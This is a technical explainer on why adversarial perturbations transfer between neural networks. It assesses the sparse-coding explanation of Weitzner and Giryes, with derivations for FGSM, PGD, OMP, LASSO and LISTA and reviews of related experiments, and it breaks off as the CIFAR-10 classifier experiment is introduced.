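# Why adversarial perturbations transfer between neural networks: the sparse-coding explanation and its limits

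## Adversarial perturbations and sparse codes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values, score each possible label and output the one with the highest score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the pixel values by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, a change too small for a person to see, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

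Neural networks often share weaknesses. A perturbation made for one network tends to fool others, and some perturbations work on thousands of different images. *On The Relationship Between Universal Adversarial Attacks And Sparse Representations* (Weitzner and Giryes, 2023) proposes that the cause lies in the images, not the networks. Its argument draws on sparse coding, a theory that describes an image as the sum of a few elements from a large fixed set.

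### Budgets and attacks

The vector x holds an image's pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the perturbation. The attacker picks a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a budget ε, which caps it. The attacker can use any δ within the budget as long as x + δ is still a valid image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives x + δ any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives it the label the attacker chose in advance.

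Most research measures the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common limit is 8/255. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across the image.

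Weitzner and Giryes use perturbation budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255 in ℓ2, both standard for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 values, three per pixel. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change one value by 128 steps or every value by about 2.3 steps. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.50. The two budgets therefore allow quite different attacks, and a result for one need not hold for the other.

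To find a damaging δ, the attacker can turn the machinery of training around. Training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower a loss L, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image so as to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every value by the full budget:

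x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This method takes one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%.

FGSM treats the loss as if it were linear in the pixel values. In a deep network it isn't, and the gradient at the starting image can mislead a few steps away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size η and recomputes the gradient at each:

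xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point if a step leaves the allowed region. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each value separately. Under an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks δ back to length ε, and the steps follow the gradient itself instead of its signs.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were similar, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles near 90 degrees to one another. So an image has many adversarial perturbations that are about equally damaging, and a theory about the "direction" of attacks has to cover a whole set of directions.

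PGD can also fail for technical reasons, such as a badly chosen step size or a gradient that rounds to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined two self-tuning versions of PGD with two other kinds of attack into AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that the user doesn't need to tune.

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which need access to the target model's gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target's internals. Some black-box attacks query the target and use its outputs to search for a perturbation. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, does this by random search. Others compute a perturbation on a separate source model, without querying the target, and then try it on the target. These attacks work only to the extent that perturbations transfer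 from the source model to the target.

### Transferability and universality

Transferability is the tendency of a perturbation made against one model to fool another, often one with a different architecture. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported both adversarial perturbations and their transferability in 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues recount that the same altered image fooled networks with different architectures and networks trained on different subsets of the data. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the surge of interest in transferability to its use in black-box attacks.

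Transfer varies in degree and isn't symmetric. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one whose training included FGSM images, a defence known as adversarial training. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images computed on itself and 40.9% of those computed on the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network misclassified only 19.6% of the images computed on the ordinary one.

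Universality concerns images where transferability concerns models. A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools a model on many different inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, first showed that such perturbations exist for large image classifiers. In their definition, a vector v is universal if its norm stays within the budget and if, for an image x drawn at random from the natural images, the model's label for x + v differs from its label for x with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a small number that sets the tolerated failure rate. They built v from a set of sample images and then tried it on images outside that set. (Later methods build such vectors in other ways.)

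A perturbation can transfer between networks without being universal across images. For example, one computed for a photograph of a panda might fool ten networks on that photograph but have no effect on a photograph of a bus. A universal perturbation could also fail to transfer, changing one network's labels for most images without affecting any other network. The measured results fall between these extremes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on the network ResNet-152 that changed that network's label on 84.0% of new images and changed between 45.5% and 50.5% of labels on five other networks. They called such perturbations "doubly universal".

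Universality has to be explained by something that different images have in common when one network processes them, and transfer by something that different networks have in common. A theory may therefore explain universality but not transfer. A cause in the data is attractive because the images are the same for every network, so it might explain both.

### Images as sums of a few atoms

A 16 × 16 pixel patch of a photograph, crossed by the slanting edge of a roof, can be stored as 256 brightness values, nearly all of them nonzero. It can also be described as a combination of standard 16 × 16 patterns, which show edges and bars at various positions, angles and widths. For example, the patch might be close to 3.0 times pattern 17 plus 1.2 times pattern 90 minus 0.5 times pattern 141, which takes only three numbers and three pattern labels to record.

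In sparse coding, the stock of patterns is called a dictionary and each pattern is an atom. The atoms are the columns of a matrix D, and the multipliers, or coefficients, form a vector α with one entry per atom. The patch x is then close to the product Dα. Because almost all entries of α are zero, α is a sparse code for x. The atoms with non-zero entries (here 17, 90 and 141) are the support of the code. Two codes can differ in their coefficients over the same support or in the support itself, which is a more drastic change because different atoms then make up the patch.

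The atoms can be learned from natural images by requiring the codes to be sparse. This idea goes back to Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, who wanted to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Their algorithm minimises the sum of two terms. One is the squared error between a patch and its reconstruction. The other is a penalty on the coefficients, which is higher when many atoms contribute than when a few do. For each patch, the algorithm finds the coefficients that minimise this sum, then shifts the atoms slightly to lower its average over many patches. They ran it on patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the algorithm had settled on 192 atoms, and the vast majority were small, oriented, edge-like patterns. These patterns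 came from the statistics of the photographs and were not built into the algorithm, which is the main reason for thinking that natural images share a dictionary at all.

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the input has dimensions. (By this definition, 192 atoms for 256 pixels is not overcomplete, though Olshausen and Field's method allows overcomplete dictionaries and they count only the "meaningful" dimensions of the input.) In an overcomplete dictionary, the atoms can't all be at right angles to each other, and an exact code is not unique.

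For example, take three atoms of length 1 in a plane, pointing east, north and north-east. The point one unit east and one unit north of the origin is exactly the sum of the first two atoms, and also exactly √2 times the third. A sparse code uses the second description because it needs only one atom. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field pointed out that the map from input to code is not purely linear, because the atoms overlap and the code uses only those it needs for a given input. The code of the sum of two images therefore need not equal the sum of their codes.

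### Noise of equal norm

Almost any change to an image changes its sparse code somewhat, so the fact that an attack changes the code means little by itself. Weitzner and Giryes therefore compare their attacks throughout with random noise of equal norm, to see whether the attacks change the code more.

A linear model shows why adversarial perturbations affect classifiers much more than random noise of the same size. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, because every change pushes the score the same way. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, so their average effect is zero, and if the weights are all about equally large, their typical effect is around εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, where n is 3,072, the attack therefore changes the score about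 55 times as much as noise with the same norm. Real networks show a wide gap too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbation changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while random vectors of the same ℓ2 length changed 10%.

Noise of equal norm controls for little besides the perturbation's size, and only for size as measured by that norm. For example, noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 has almost the same ℓ∞ norm as an attack that changes every value by the full 8/255, but its ℓ2 norm is only about 58% of the attack's.

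The gap in spatial frequency is larger. A cloudless sky has mostly low frequencies because it varies slowly from pixel to pixel, while gravel has high ones. Noise drawn independently for each pixel spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, but Olshausen and Field note that the lowest frequencies account for most of the variance in natural scenes. Atoms learned from photographs are smooth and elongated. Unlike pixel-by-pixel noise, a perturbation with some smooth structure may therefore overlap strongly with some atoms and hardly at all with others, whether or not it fools any classifier.

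Resemblance to natural images raises the same difficulty more generally. The gradient that produces an attack passes back through filters trained on photographs, and it can pick up traces of edges and textures. Weitzner and Giryes remark that their perturbations come from a classifier "fitted to the small subspace of natural images". When they repeated one analysis with a random dictionary instead of the learned one, the attacks showed no preference for particular atoms, so the method of analysis alone is unlikely to explain the preference found with the learned dictionary. But this test can't separate fragile atoms from merely image-like ones, because a random dictionary contains no image-like atoms.

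Sharper controls would include noise with the same frequency spectrum as the attack but scrambled phases, or an unrelated photograph scaled to the attack's norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried something close to the second when they scaled the average of their images to the norm of the universal perturbation. It fooled the network on far fewer images than the universal perturbation did. So looking like a photograph is not enough to fool a network, but it might still disturb a sparse code more than noise does. The comparisons with random noise don't rule this out.

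### The proposal

Weitzner and Giryes' explanation is a chain of testable claims. Natural images have sparse codes over a shared dictionary D. Some directions of D are fragile, meaning that a small change to an image along them causes a large change in its code. The usual measures of this fragility are mutual coherence, which is the largest overlap between two atoms, and the singular values of D. Attacks on neural networks change images along these fragile directions, even though attackers compute the attacks without a dictionary. Attacks are therefore shared across images, because the images share a dictionary, and across models, because the fragility is a property of the data that every model has to work with.

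Damage to an image's sparse code can explain a classifier's errors only with one more premise. An ordinary classifier never computes a sparse code, so the features it has learned must depend on the image in roughly the way the code does. Weitzner and Giryes support this premise with experiments rather than a proof. They look for traces of network attacks in sparse codes, and they also build perturbations from a dictionary and test them on networks. They call the result a "possible explanation", and there are others. For instance, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) locates a cause inside the network, in the way it packs many features into few dimensions. But if the weakness is in the data, the same perturbations should also disrupt a classical algorithm that computes sparse codes without a neural network.

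## How a sparse code is computed and how a small input change can overturn it

Given a dictionary D and an image x, the ideal sparse code uses the fewest atoms that reproduce x to within a permitted error. Trying every support is impractical because a dictionary of 400 atoms has more than 10¹⁹ supports of ten atoms. The usual algorithms either pick atoms one at a time or replace the count of atoms with a penalty that is easier to minimise.

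### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks atoms one at a time. It tracks a residual, the part of the image that the chosen atoms don't yet reproduce, which starts as the image itself. In each round, OMP takes the inner product of the residual with every atom and adds the atom whose inner product has the largest absolute value to the support. Cai and Wang, in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Signal Recovery With Noise*, call this the atom "most correlated with the current residuals". OMP then refits the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares and subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the image x to get the new residual. Refitting leaves the residual perpendicular to every chosen atom, so OMP never picks the same atom twice.

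The user chooses whether OMP stops after a fixed number of atoms or once the residual is shorter than a set error tolerance. Weitzner and Giryes use both rules, and the choice affects how a perturbation can change the code. With a tolerance, any part of the perturbation that the chosen atoms can't reproduce stays in the residual, and OMP may add more atoms to account for it. With a fixed number of atoms, the code can't grow, but the perturbation can still change which atoms OMP picks.

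### LASSO and iterative soft thresholding

LASSO finds the code α that minimises the same kind of sum as Olshausen and Field's algorithm, a squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients:

½‖x − Dα‖₂² + β‖α‖₁

Here ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (their ℓ1 norm), and β sets the weight of this sum relative to the error.

The case of a single coefficient w shows why this penalty produces exact zeros. Suppose the error alone is smallest at w = z, so the objective is ½(w − z)² + β|w|. Moving w away from zero lowers the error at a rate of at most |z| and raises the penalty at a rate of β. If |z| is below β, the objective is therefore smallest at w = 0. If |z| is above β, the minimum is at z moved towards zero by β. This rule is called soft thresholding.

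When atoms overlap, each coefficient affects the best value of the others, and one round of thresholding isn't enough. The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from α₀ = 0 and repeats

αₜ₊₁ = S(αₜ + (1/L) · Dᵀ(x − Dαₜ))

Here x − Dαₜ is the current residual, and multiplying it by Dᵀ gives its inner product with every atom. The algorithm moves each coefficient a little in the direction that reduces the error, and S then soft-thresholds the result by β/L. The constant L has to exceed the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which keeps the steps short enough for the algorithm to converge. FISTA, a faster variant, adds momentum but may still need several dozen iterations for an accurate code (Gregor and LeCun, 2010, *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*).

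### Coherence, singular values and restricted isometry

How far a small change in the image can move the code depends on how much the atoms overlap. The simplest measure of overlap is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length 1. It is 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular to each other and close to 1 if two of them nearly coincide.

*Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016) restates a classical guarantee based on μ. If an image has an exact code with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero entries, then no other code is as sparse, and OMP will find it. So will basis pursuit, which picks the code with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that reproduce the image exactly. For μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so the guarantee covers codes of up to five atoms. For μ = 0.5 it covers only codes of one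 atom. A single pair of highly correlated atoms is enough to make μ large and the limit low, even if all other pairs are nearly uncorrelated.

If the support stays fixed, the matrix D_S formed by its atoms maps codes to images, stretching some codes more than others. The singular values of D_S are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. Recovering a code from an image means dividing by these factors, so a perturbation of length ε can change the code by as much as ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value.

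This calculation fails for a whole overcomplete dictionary because some nonzero codes map to zero. If the atoms point east, north and north-east, for instance, the code (1, 1, −√2) maps to zero. The useful singular values are those of small groups of atoms, which are the ones Weitzner and Giryes compute.

The restricted isometry property covers all small groups at once. A dictionary has the property of order s, with constant ρ, if every code with at most s non-zero entries satisfies

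(1 − ρ)‖α‖₂² ≤ ‖Dα‖₂² ≤ (1 + ρ)‖α‖₂²

In other words, the squared singular values of every group of s atoms lie between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains why codes with k atoms require the property of order 2k. Two such codes can differ in up to 2k entries, and they give the same image if D maps their difference to zero. A ρ below 1 rules this out, but if ρ is only just below 1, two very different codes can still give almost the same image.

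Large random matrices have this property with high probability. It is harder to guarantee for dictionaries learned from photographs. Gregor and LeCun describe theirs as edge-like filters that cover the range of positions, frequencies and orientations, and neighbouring filters in such a set will tend to overlap.

### Two atoms ten degrees apart

Let d₁ and d₂ be two atoms, each a vector of pixel values with length 1, with an angle of 10 degrees between them. Their inner product is 0.985, and the two patterns look nearly identical. The input x = d₁ has the code (1, 0).

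The principal directions are the sum and the difference of the atoms. D maps the unit-length code (1, 1)/√2 to (d₁ + d₂)/√2, which has length 1.41. It maps the unit-length code (1, −1)/√2 to (d₁ − d₂)/√2, which has length only 0.123 because the two atoms nearly cancel. These two lengths are the singular values of D.

Now add a perturbation of length 0.1 that points from d₁ towards d₂. The vector d₂ − d₁ has length 0.174, so the perturbation is 0.574 times that vector, and

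x + δ = d₁ + 0.574(d₂ − d₁) = 0.426 d₁ + 0.574 d₂

The exact code changes from (1, 0) to about (0.43, 0.57), making d₂ the dominant atom. This is a change of 0.81, which is 0.1 divided by 0.123. A perturbation of the same length along d₁ + d₂ gives the code (1.05, 0.05), a change of only about 0.07, so the direction of the perturbation alters its effect by more than a factor of eleven.

A small input change can overturn a sparse code even when that code is unique. The code (1, 0) was the only one-atom code for x, and even the coherence guarantee covers it, since ½(1 + 1/0.985) is just above 1.

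If random noise of length 0.1 is added to an image with 3,072 values, its component along d₂ − d₁ would typically move the code by only about 0.015. A large dictionary may have many weak directions, and the noise will have a small component along each, but an attacker can put the whole perturbation along the worst one. Weitzner and Giryes later build an attack on this principle, using the dictionary's smallest singular value.

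### What the ℓ1 penalty changes

The exact two-atom code does not account for sparsity. The table adds results for LASSO with β = 0.1 and for OMP limited to one atom. These results cover the same perturbations and one that points directly away from d₂.

| Input | Exact two-atom code | LASSO, β = 0.1 | OMP, one atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (1, 0) | (0.90, 0) | (1, 0) |
| d₁ moved 0.1 towards d₂ | (0.43, 0.57) | (0.38, 0.52) | (0, 0.99) |
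| d₁ moved 0.1 away from d₂ | (1.57, −0.57) | (0.91, 0) | (1.01, 0) |
| d₁ moved 0.1 along d₁ + d₂ | (1.05, 0.05) | (1.00, 0) | (1.10, 0) |

The penalty almost eliminates the damage when the perturbation moves the input away from d₂, but has little effect when it moves the input towards d₂. Moving away requires a code with coefficients of opposite sign that largely cancel, which has an ℓ1 norm of 2.15. For any β above 0.009, LASSO gets a lower objective by dropping the second atom and leaving nearly all of the perturbation in the residual. Moving towards d₂ doesn't increase the ℓ1 norm, which is 1 for (1, 0), (0.43, 0.57) and (0, 1). The penalty shrinks both coefficients by the same amount, so the larger one stays larger.

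When β is larger, it takes a larger perturbation to bring the second atom into the code. For small perturbations towards d₂, LASSO keeps that atom's coefficient at zero until the perturbation reaches a length of about 0.088β. This margin is thin because LASSO leaves an atom out only while its inner product with the residual is at most β, and for the clean input the second atom's inner product is already 0.985β. Stability theorems for classifiers built on sparse codes depend on margins of this kind. But for every β small enough to give a non-zero code, the dominant atom switches at the same perturbation length, 0.087, which is half the distance between the atoms.

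Limiting OMP to one atom makes the change more abrupt. Below 0.087 the support doesn't change, and above it d₂ replaces d₁ completely. If OMP stops at an error tolerance instead, the result depends on the tolerance. OMP picks d₂ first, which leaves a residual of length 0.074. It stops there if the tolerance is 0.08, but at 0.05 it adds d₁ and returns (0.43, 0.57). Sparsity therefore protects against codes that rely on cancellation, but not against the exchange of one atom for a near-duplicate, since both codes are equally sparse.

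### LISTA: the algorithm as a trained network

Near-duplicate atoms also make sparse coding slow. With L = 2 and β = 0.1, the first step of ISTA on the clean input d₁ gives the coefficients (0.45, 0.44), as if both atoms were present. The difference between them then grows by less than 0.008 per step, so ISTA needs about 300 steps to remove the second atom.

Gregor and LeCun wanted sparse codes fast enough for real-time object recognition, and they got them by turning ISTA into a neural network. One can rewrite the ISTA step as

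αₜ₊₁ = S(Wx + Mαₜ), with W = Dᵀ/L and M = I − DᵀD/L

where I is the identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries of M let atoms compete: when two atoms have a positive inner product, a positive coefficient on one lowers the other. If the number of steps is fixed, the whole computation is a feed-forward network in which every layer has the same M and the soft threshold serves as the nonlinearity. This network is LISTA, short for learned ISTA. Instead of calculating W, M and the thresholds from the dictionary, Gregor and LeCun trained them. They first computed accurate codes for many image patches with a slow algorithm and then adjusted the network by gradient descent to bring its output close to those codes.

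In a test on 10 × 10 patches of photographs with a dictionary of 400 atoms, an encoder with one matrix and one threshold had a squared error of 4.82. LISTA had an error of 2.45 after one iteration and 1.62 after seven. FISTA had an error of 22 after one iteration and took 35 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA.

In exchange for its speed, LISTA is meant to produce good codes only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, as Gregor and LeCun point out. An adversarial image may well fall outside that distribution, so an attack on LISTA can exploit flaws in the trained matrices as well as weak directions of the dictionary. To tell the two apart, one has to try the same perturbation on OMP or LASSO, which use the dictionary itself.

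### A ReLU layer as a thresholding step

Most image classifiers use a simpler nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. It is also a form of soft thresholding. If the coefficient w in the one-variable problem must be non-negative, the objective is ½(w − z)² + βw. Its minimum is at z − β if that is positive and at zero otherwise, which is ReLU(z − β). *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey, 2020) uses this identity to treat each layer of a network as an approximate sparse coder.

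A network layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. If the rows of the weight matrix are the atoms of a dictionary D and every bias is −β, the layer computes ReLU(Dᵀx − β). The first step of non-negative ISTA from α₀ = 0 gives the same vector, scaled by 1/L. Papyan and colleagues note that requiring non-negative coefficients loses no generality, because one can add the negative of each atom to the dictionary.

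Papyan and colleagues extend this to a whole convolutional network, one whose layers apply the same small filters at every position. They assume that the image has a sparse code over a first dictionary, that this code itself has a sparse code over a second dictionary, and so on:

x = D₁α₁, α₁ = D₂α₂, …, with every αᵢ sparse

The natural way to estimate these codes is to multiply x by D₁ᵀ, threshold the result, multiply that by D₂ᵀ, threshold again, and so on for each layer. With non-negative soft thresholding, this layered thresholding algorithm is identical to the forward pass of a convolutional ReLU network, the computation that turns an image into the network's output.

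They also prove that layered soft thresholding, in a two-sided version that allows negative coefficients, can find the correct supports. For one layer, the code must have fewer than

½(1 + (1/μ) · |α_min|/|α_max|) − (1/μ) · ε/|α_max|

non-zero entries, where α_min and α_max are the smallest and largest non-zero coefficients and ε bounds the noise. (In a convolutional dictionary both the count and the noise bound are local, so a large image can have many non-zero entries in total.) The threshold must also suit the dictionary. Even then the coefficients come out slightly wrong, with or without noise, because the network has no least-squares step like the one in OMP.

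These conditions are hard to meet. Papyan and colleagues confirmed the theorem on synthetic signals whose dictionaries had a coherence below 0.005. In a five-layer test with coefficients of widely varying size, layered thresholding failed to find the correct supports, though basis pursuit in each layer still gave accurate codes. For the two atoms 10 degrees apart and noise of length 0.1, the limit is about 0.9 atoms, so the theorem doesn't cover even a code with one atom.

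### Whether trained networks recover the code

A forward pass matches layered thresholding algebraically for any weights, including random ones, so the match can't show that training has turned the weights into a dictionary of natural images. Where a trained bias is positive, its β is negative, and the "penalty" rewards large coefficients. In *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) build on the same model but state that its assumptions don't hold in their experiments with real images and learned networks, because they have no access to the true dictionaries.

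Even a network trained to encode its input sparsely can fail to recover the right code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no encoder with one matrix and one nonlinearity can recover all codes with up to k atoms, for k of at least 2, when the code has more entries than the input has dimensions. This is true even when the restricted isometry property makes recovery possible by other methods. Extra layers can help, as LISTA shows, but the learned dictionary may also be wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the dictionaries these encoders learned pointed in substantially wrong directions. FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but not with the learned one. Training an image classifier does even less to favor the right atoms, since it rewards correct labels rather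 than reconstruction.

The direction that most damages an exact code has the least effect on a single layer. A layer multiplies by Dᵀ, which scales a perturbation by the singular values, whereas exact coding divides by them. In the two-atom example, the perturbation of length 0.1 along d₂ − d₁ changes Dᵀx by only 0.012, while the one along d₁ + d₂ changes it by 0.14. A threshold can make the smaller change alter which atoms are active, but only if the threshold lies in a narrow range. With a threshold of 0.99, for example, the output goes from (0.010, 0) to (0.001, 0.004), and later layers would have to amplify that difference before it could affect a label.

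Any method that codes both atoms correctly is fragile, because it must return (1, 0) for d₁ and (0, 1) for d₂. Its output therefore changes by 1.41 when its input changes by only 0.174. This is true of every algorithm and architecture, which is the best reason to attribute the weakness to the data. A classifier shares the weakness only if it distinguishes such near-duplicate atoms and its labels depend on the difference.

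## What attacks on neural networks do to sparse codes

Weitzner and Giryes attack a LISTA network and then give the same perturbed inputs to OMP and LASSO, which have no trained weights. If the perturbation exploits only LISTA's weights, it should affect OMP and LASSO no more than noise does.

### From LISTA to OMP and LASSO

The data are synthetic. The dictionary has 500 atoms in 250 dimensions, with random Gaussian entries and every atom scaled to length 1. Each signal is a sum of 50 randomly chosen atoms with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. The LISTA network has 16 layers and trains for 1,000 epochs, with 200,000 new signals in each epoch and the true code as its target.

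PGD then takes 40 steps to raise the squared error of LISTA's code. The main text gives the ℓ2 budget as 0.3 and the supplement as 0.5, but Weitzner and Giryes report very similar results for other values. They compare the perturbation with random noise of the same ℓ2 norm on 1,000 test signals. A typical signal has an ℓ2 norm of √50, about 7.1, so the perturbation's norm is about 4% or 7% of the signal's.

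They split the squared error of each code into three parts:

- **Excess** error comes from atoms that were absent from the original code and are present after the perturbation.
- **Missing** error comes from atoms that were present and have dropped out.
- **In-support** error comes from atoms that are present both times but with different coefficients.

The two atoms ten degrees apart illustrate the split. When a perturbation changed the one-atom OMP code from (1, 0) to (0, 0.99), the excess error was 0.98, the missing error was 1 and the in-support error was zero. LASSO's code for the same input was (0.38, 0.52). Compared with (1, 0), it had an excess error of 0.27, a missing error of zero and an in-support error of 0.38.

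PGD did significantly more damage than noise to LISTA, to LASSO, and to OMP when it stopped at an error tolerance. Lowering LASSO's β made it more sensitive to both and widened the gap between their effects. Part of the damage was specific to the attacked network, since a second LISTA with different weights had about 20% less error from the same perturbations.

Only OMP limited to 50 atoms did no worse under PGD than under noise (p = 0.58 in a t-test). Its error was also much lower than when OMP used a tolerance instead. Weitzner and Giryes explain that the limit cuts off many of the excess atoms, and compare it to defences that prune a network's features.

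Geometry supports this explanation, since only about a fifth of the energy of random noise lies in the 50-dimensional space that the correct atoms span. With a tight tolerance, OMP has to add wrong atoms to reproduce the rest, whereas a limit of 50 atoms leaves most of it in the residual. But the limit also gives OMP the true number of atoms, which nobody knows for a photograph.

LASSO's settings leave it just as exposed. The supplement lists β values of 0.0001 and 0.00005. Noise of length 0.3 typically has an inner product of about 0.019 with an atom, far above both, so LASSO has to code nearly all of the perturbation instead of treating it as error. (Some software divides the squared error by the number of measurements. That would make the effective β up to 0.025, which is still only about the size of a typical inner product.)

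Despite this exception, OMP could still be vulnerable when it knows the number of atoms. For 50 random atoms in 250 dimensions, the smallest singular value is about 0.55. If OMP finds the correct support, a perturbation of length 0.3 along the weakest direction would cause a squared error of about 0.30, while random noise of the same length would cause about 0.02. An attack could therefore do about thirteen times as much damage as noise without changing which atoms OMP selects. The perturbation from LISTA did no detectable extra damage to this version of OMP, so it probably aligns little with the weak directions of the atoms in use. It affected the other versions of OMP and LASSO mostly through atoms that should have been left out.

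The advantage of the synthetic test over tests on photographs is that a Gaussian dictionary has no edges, textures or smooth patterns, so the attack can't disturb the code merely by looking like an image. The test's weakness is its source model, LISTA. Unlike a classifier, LISTA was trained to compute the same codes that OMP and LASSO compute, and methods that approximate the same function can be expected to share some of their errors.

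### Other attacks on sparse recovery

Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*, attacked ISTA without a source network, using the gradients of its own iterations. The task was to recover codes with 1,500 entries, five of them non-zero, from 256 noisy random measurements by solving LASSO. An attack that changed each measurement by at most 0.025, about 2% of its typical size, made ISTA converge more slowly and to a substantially different code. Over 1,200 trials, the attacks also worked on ADMM, a different algorithm for the same objective. This confirms that sparse recovery can be fragile even without learning, but the test didn't compare the attacks with noise of equal size, so it doesn't show how much more damage they do.

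A five-layer LISTA was more sensitive than ISTA run to convergence. Adversarial training made it less sensitive but slightly reduced its accuracy on clean inputs. With ADMM, even ordinary training reduced the sensitivity. Sofer and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of iterations, the matrices in each step bound how fast the output can change with the input. LISTA learns those matrices, so some of its sensitivity comes from its weights and not from the dictionary.

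The coding objective matters as well. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a stability bound for codes that minimise the LASSO objective plus a second penalty, λ₂‖α‖₂². Let Δx be the difference between two inputs and Δα the difference between their optimal codes. The conditions for a minimum imply

‖DΔα‖₂² + 2λ₂‖Δα‖₂² ≤ (DΔα)ᵀΔx

The right-hand side is at most ‖DΔα‖₂ · ‖Δx‖₂. Moving the first term across leaves an expression of the form u‖Δx‖₂ − u², which never exceeds ‖Δx‖₂²/4. It follows that

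‖Δα‖₂ ≤ ‖Δx‖₂ / (2√(2λ₂))

This bound holds for any dictionary, however much its atoms overlap. For the two atoms ten degrees apart, with λ₂ = 0.1 and no ℓ1 penalty, the perturbation that changed the exact code by 0.81 changes the new code by only 0.057. However, the code for d₁ becomes (0.49, 0.42), which hardly distinguishes d₁ from d₂. Not every model that processes the same data therefore has to be as fragile as the exact code.

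Medical imaging offers a way to test whether perturbations transfer to networks that were not trained to imitate a sparse coder. An MRI scan is faster if the scanner takes fewer measurements, but software then has to fill in the missing data. The classical method searches for an image that fits the measurements and has a small ℓ1 norm in a wavelet dictionary, a fixed set of patterns at different scales. An earlier study by Antun and colleagues found that perturbations made for neural networks barely affected this method, and concluded that it was more robust than the networks.

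Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, pointed out that a fair comparison needs perturbations made for each method. With such perturbations for ten knee scans, they found that ℓ1 reconstruction was vulnerable too. Perturbations made for ℓ1 reconstruction had only a mild effect on U-net, a convolutional network, and the effect in the other direction was also relatively mild. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, had already found standard reconstruction networks resilient to attack in a comparison with total-variation minimisation, which favours images with few changes between neighbouring pixels.

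The mild transfer is hard to explain by the data alone, because both methods received the same scans with the same measurements missing, yet each was most vulnerable to different perturbations. The evidence is limited to ten images and to reconstruction, where a method has to recover every pixel rather than predict a label. Still, it shows that two methods can be fragile on the same data but in different directions.

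### A classifier and a separate sparse coder

Weitzner and Giryes next attack WideResNet28, an ordinary convolutional image classifier often used in robustness tests on CIFAR-10. Photographs don't come with a known dictionary, so they train a second network, ConvLISTA, to learn one. It has three ISTA steps and a convolutional dictionary of 64 filters, each 7 × 7 pixels. They train it to reconstruct the images accurately, without using labels. The classifier never receives ConvLISTA's codes, and the attack doesn't use ConvLISTA.

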